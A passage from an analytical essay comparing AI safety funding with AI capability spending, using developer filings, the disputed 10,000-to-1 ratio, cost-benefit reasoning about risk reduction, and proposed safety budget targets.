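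Developers' financial accounts come closer to what most people mean by capability spending. Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Both sums include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so its prospectus isn't public.

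A company's net loss is not a measure of its spending. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of this came from largely noncash accounting adjustments, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). The operating loss was $693 million.

Anthropic's future commitments are also easy to misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up contracts worth roughly $800 billion, running as late as 2036. Comparing one year's safety grants with that total would give a ratio of about 1 to 1,200, which is misleading because the contracts cover a decade.

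The cost of training runs is the narrowest of the usual measures of capability spending. It understates the total because it leaves out the experiments that come before a run and most of the researchers' pay. Anthropic's filing doesn't seem to list this cost separately, and Tom's Hardware could estimate only a combined figure for training, research and internal use.

Comparing safety funding with public research budgets can give absurd results if the two figures cover different places. Britain's main research funder plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI by the end of the decade, or roughly $540 million a year over four years. The $660 million for safety is more than that, but it comes mostly from American donors and isn't specifically tied to British research.

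### One year, several ratios

The table divides 2025 comparison figures by two safety sums: a round $0.5 billion, for illustration, and the $0.66 billion total.

| Comparison figure for 2025 | Sum | Ratio with $0.5B for safety | Ratio with $0.66B for safety | Includes serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of four firms | $410B | 1 to 820 | 1 to 620 | Yes |
| Leading developers' computing for research and training (rough estimate) | $123B | 1 to 250 | 1 to 190 | No |
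| Anthropic's operating expenses | $12.65B | 1 to 25 | 1 to 19 | Yes |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | $7.33B | 1 to 15 | 1 to 11 | Yes |

The $123 billion is 30% of the $410 billion, based on the assumption that leading developers used half of the capacity, near the top of Epoch AI's estimate, and devoted 60% of their part to research and training. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use was at least 51% in the first half of 2025 and 66% a year later. Other developers may divide their computing power differently. The estimate also counts a chip's full price in the year of purchase, though the chip will work for several years.

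The last two rows compare safety money from many organisations with the spending of one company. They show scale, but they aren't estimates of the global split between safety and capability spending.

The first ratio improves to about 1 to 380 for 2026, even though capital expenditure rises by 78%. This compares $729 billion for the four firms with about $1.94 billion for safety, which includes the $1.85 billion funders expected and roughly $90 million for the two institutes. Much of the improvement depends on grants that funders had only forecast, some of which cover several years.

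### The safety money inside the denominator

All the ratios in the table either leave out developers' spending on safety research or count it as capability spending. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this is a serious error, though they don't show how large it is. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), the company didn't disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus. It warned investors that the returns on that spending are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

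Anthropic said that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week of July 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of that year. If safety took 6% of that sum, it cost about $360 million in six months, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. This is a rough estimate. The true figure could be well below $360 million, because internal use includes work other than AI research and one week may not represent six months, but the estimate also leaves out safety researchers' salaries.

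The two accounts agree on the 6% figure but interpret the accompanying 12% figure differently, which makes the 12% less reliable. Unlike Soni, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing.

Counting developers' own safety spending as safety rather than capability spending changes the ratio greatly. If developers spent 1% of the roughly $123 billion for research and training on safety, total safety funding would be $1.89 billion and the ratio would be 1 to 64 instead of 1 to 190. If they all spent 6%, as Anthropic may, the ratio would be about 1 to 14. Nothing suggests that they all do, but the unpublished share that a handful of companies spend on safety affects the ratio more than any likely error in the grant totals.

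Some costs of safety wouldn't appear in a research budget. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such a delay could cost more in lost sales than a year of safety research costs. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, still thinks it downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

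### The claim of 10,000 to 1

The most extreme ratio in wide use puts world spending on AI capabilities at 10,000 times spending on AI safety. *Safety Research & Resources* (2025), a page in an online reference work on AI risk, attributes it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. No dated speech or article by Russell has been found that gives the figure in his own words, so its date and original meaning are uncertain. Calling it a ratio attributed to Russell is safer than quoting it as his estimate.

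A possible basis appears on the same page, which puts company spending on building artificial general intelligence at more than $100 billion and public-sector safety research at about $10 million. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives 10,000.

But the $10 million can't be the total public funding for safety, because the page lists about $160 million in government programmes: $10 million in the United States, $100 million in Britain and $50 million in Canada. Perhaps the claim originally concerned American public money alone, in which case it compared one government's spending with that of companies around the world. The ratio is about 625 to 1 with the $160 million, and between 250 and 400 to 1 with the page's estimate of all safety funding, $250–400 million.

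A companion page, *Safety Spending at Scale*, puts safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion and the ratio at roughly 100 or 150 to 1. Ratios within the same reference work therefore differ by a factor of up to 100, although both pages use about the same figure for capability spending.

The 10,000 to 1 ratio fails as a claim about all safety money, even with the capability figure most favourable to it. If capability spending in 2025 is taken as $410 billion of capital expenditure, the ratio implies $41 million for safety. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than eight times that. Older figures don't support the ratio either. An estimated $9 million went to AI safety in 2017, which would imply $90 billion of capability spending that year, long before the present boom.

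A narrower version could still be true. Fortune (2026) reported, in an article featuring Russell's warnings about the AI race, that analysts expected US capital expenditure on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. CAISI's budget is $10 million, which makes the ratio more than 60,000 to 1. This ratio shows how little the US government spends on its testing body, but it is a poor measure of safety research as a whole. Russell's complaint in the article, that regulators have not restrained the companies, doesn't depend on a ratio.

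Other estimates are less extreme. Tom Barnes, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimated that $250 goes to capabilities for every $1 spent on safety, and discussed the figure on a Future of Life Institute podcast. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an online appeal for more alignment funding, uses a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If capability spending means the $410 billion, safety spending would be $1.64 billion by Barnes's ratio and $410 million by the letter's. Grants and institute budgets for 2025 fall between those amounts. Barnes's ratio could fit those grants and budgets if he used a narrower measure of capability spending.

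### From a small share to underinvestment

People who cite these ratios usually want to show that safety gets too little money. Their argument needs three premises:

- Safety money and capability money are comparable.
- The ratio measures both correctly.
- Additional safety spending would do more good than it costs.

The argument depends almost entirely on its last premise. If another $1 billion for safety would do more than $1 billion of good, society is underinvesting, whether safety currently gets 0.1% of the money or 40%. If it would do less, a tiny share is no reason to spend it. The ratio matters only as indirect evidence about what the next $1 billion would achieve.

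A low ratio does provide some evidence that good safety projects remain unfunded, because sensible funders pay for the most promising projects first, and a small field is more likely than a large one to have good projects left over. It also shows that an increase would be affordable. Doubling the $0.66 billion would cost the equivalent of 0.16% of the four firms' capital expenditure. The *Belief-Consistency Letter* uses this point to argue that people who think catastrophe unlikely and reject a pause in AI development can support more alignment research without giving up much else.

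A better argument for the last premise starts from the size of the risk. Stanford economist Charles Jones explains in a Stanford GSB article (2026) that if society values a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000, more than annual US output per person (about $86,000). He concludes that even a 1% risk can justify economically large measures.

By his numbers, an extra $1 billion, or about $3 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, is worth spending if it cuts each person's chance of being killed by AI by at least about one in 3.4 million. Someone who believes the risk is 1% only has to think the money would remove 1/34,000 of that risk. But anyone who puts the risk at one in ten million should reject the spending, at least on these grounds.

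This calculation requires an estimate of how much risk the money would remove, not a figure for capability spending. Nobody has a reliable estimate. The money could even do harm if research meant for safety speeds up dangerous capabilities, a possibility Open Philanthropy considered before it funded agent benchmarks.

### Objections to the comparison

Safety research often needs less hardware than capability research, so equal numbers of researchers could lead to very unequal spending. Leaving hardware out of the comparison narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Anthropic's expenses other than computing and infrastructure came to $5.32 billion in 2025, about eight times the $0.66 billion for safety. However, the $5.32 billion also includes sales, marketing and the company's own safety staff.

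Capability budgets also pay for safety testing, as Anthropic's figures show. This is a good objection to any ratio that uses a developer's whole budget as the denominator, but not to the claim that safety gets too little, because some of the testing protects the product more than the public. For example, a bank wants a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers, so a developer would pay to prevent insults even if nobody worried about catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't assess the objection properly unless developers publish their safety spending by purpose.

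The shortage of people is a more practical worry. The year's outside funding would already come to $600,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people in the September 2025 staff tally, even counting those who work for AI companies. If there aren't enough good researchers or grantmakers, another billion dollars might push up salaries or pay for weak projects. Funders can train more people, but that takes years, so the best budget for next year could be much smaller than the best budget for 2030.

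AI systems that do research might change this. If they could do useful safety work, funders could buy computing power instead of waiting for people to train, and the gap in hardware needs between safety and capability research would narrow. This would help only if automation didn't speed up capability research even more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing data may not show which of the two it speeds up more. One measure the paper proposes is the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, which would help show whether capital is replacing people.

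The most fundamental objection is that a low share for safety doesn't show what the best share would be. Inspecting a bridge costs a small fraction of building it, but that doesn't mean engineers should spend as much on inspections as on steel. The denominator, capability spending, can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If safety funding had stayed at $0.66 billion in 2026, growth in capability spending alone would have worsened the ratio from 1:620 to about 1:1,100.

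I think this objection shows that we can't work out the right safety budget from the ratio, but it would go too far to treat capability spending as irrelevant. More powerful models can bring new dangers and need more testing. Anthropic says in its prospectus that developing highly advanced models could increase the risk of harm. Safety needs may therefore grow with capability spending, though there is no reason to expect them to grow at the same rate.

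### Proposed targets

The best-known target comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who want a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They cite the stakes and the number of unsolved technical problems. These reasons support a large increase but don't show why a third would be better than a fifth or a half.

The one-third target applies to research budgets, not capital expenditure. A third of the $410 billion in capital expenditure would be $137 billion, much of it taken from money for ordinary cloud services. A third of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for Anthropic's training, research and internal use would be almost $2 billion for safety in half a year, compared with perhaps $360 million at the July rate.

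The shortage of safety specialists is less of a problem for this proposal than for a sudden increase in grants. A developer already employs people who understand its models, and it could move them and their computing power from capability work to safety. It could also reach the target by relabelling dual-purpose work, such as training on human feedback, as safety without changing what anyone does.

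Other proposals set a fixed sum instead of a share. *Safety Spending at Scale* cites a model-based recommendation to raise annual safety funding from about $500 million to $2–5 billion, with the highest returns in alignment theory and governance. That would still be only about 0.5–1.2% of the four firms' 2025 capital expenditure. A fixed sum doesn't rise when companies build more data centres. This is an advantage if there are too few useful projects to absorb more money, but a weakness if the danger grows with computing power.

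Under Jones's reasoning, the target would instead depend on how much risk the money can remove. Suppose Americans face a 1% risk of death from AI over 20 years. Eliminating it would be worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year. If safety spending could remove a tenth of the risk, it would be worth up to $500 per person a year, or $170 billion a year for the country. That is more than the rough estimate of what leading developers spent on computing for research and training in 2025. If safety spending could remove only a thousandth of the risk, the limit would be $1.7 billion a year, slightly less than funders and the two institutes expect to provide in 2026.
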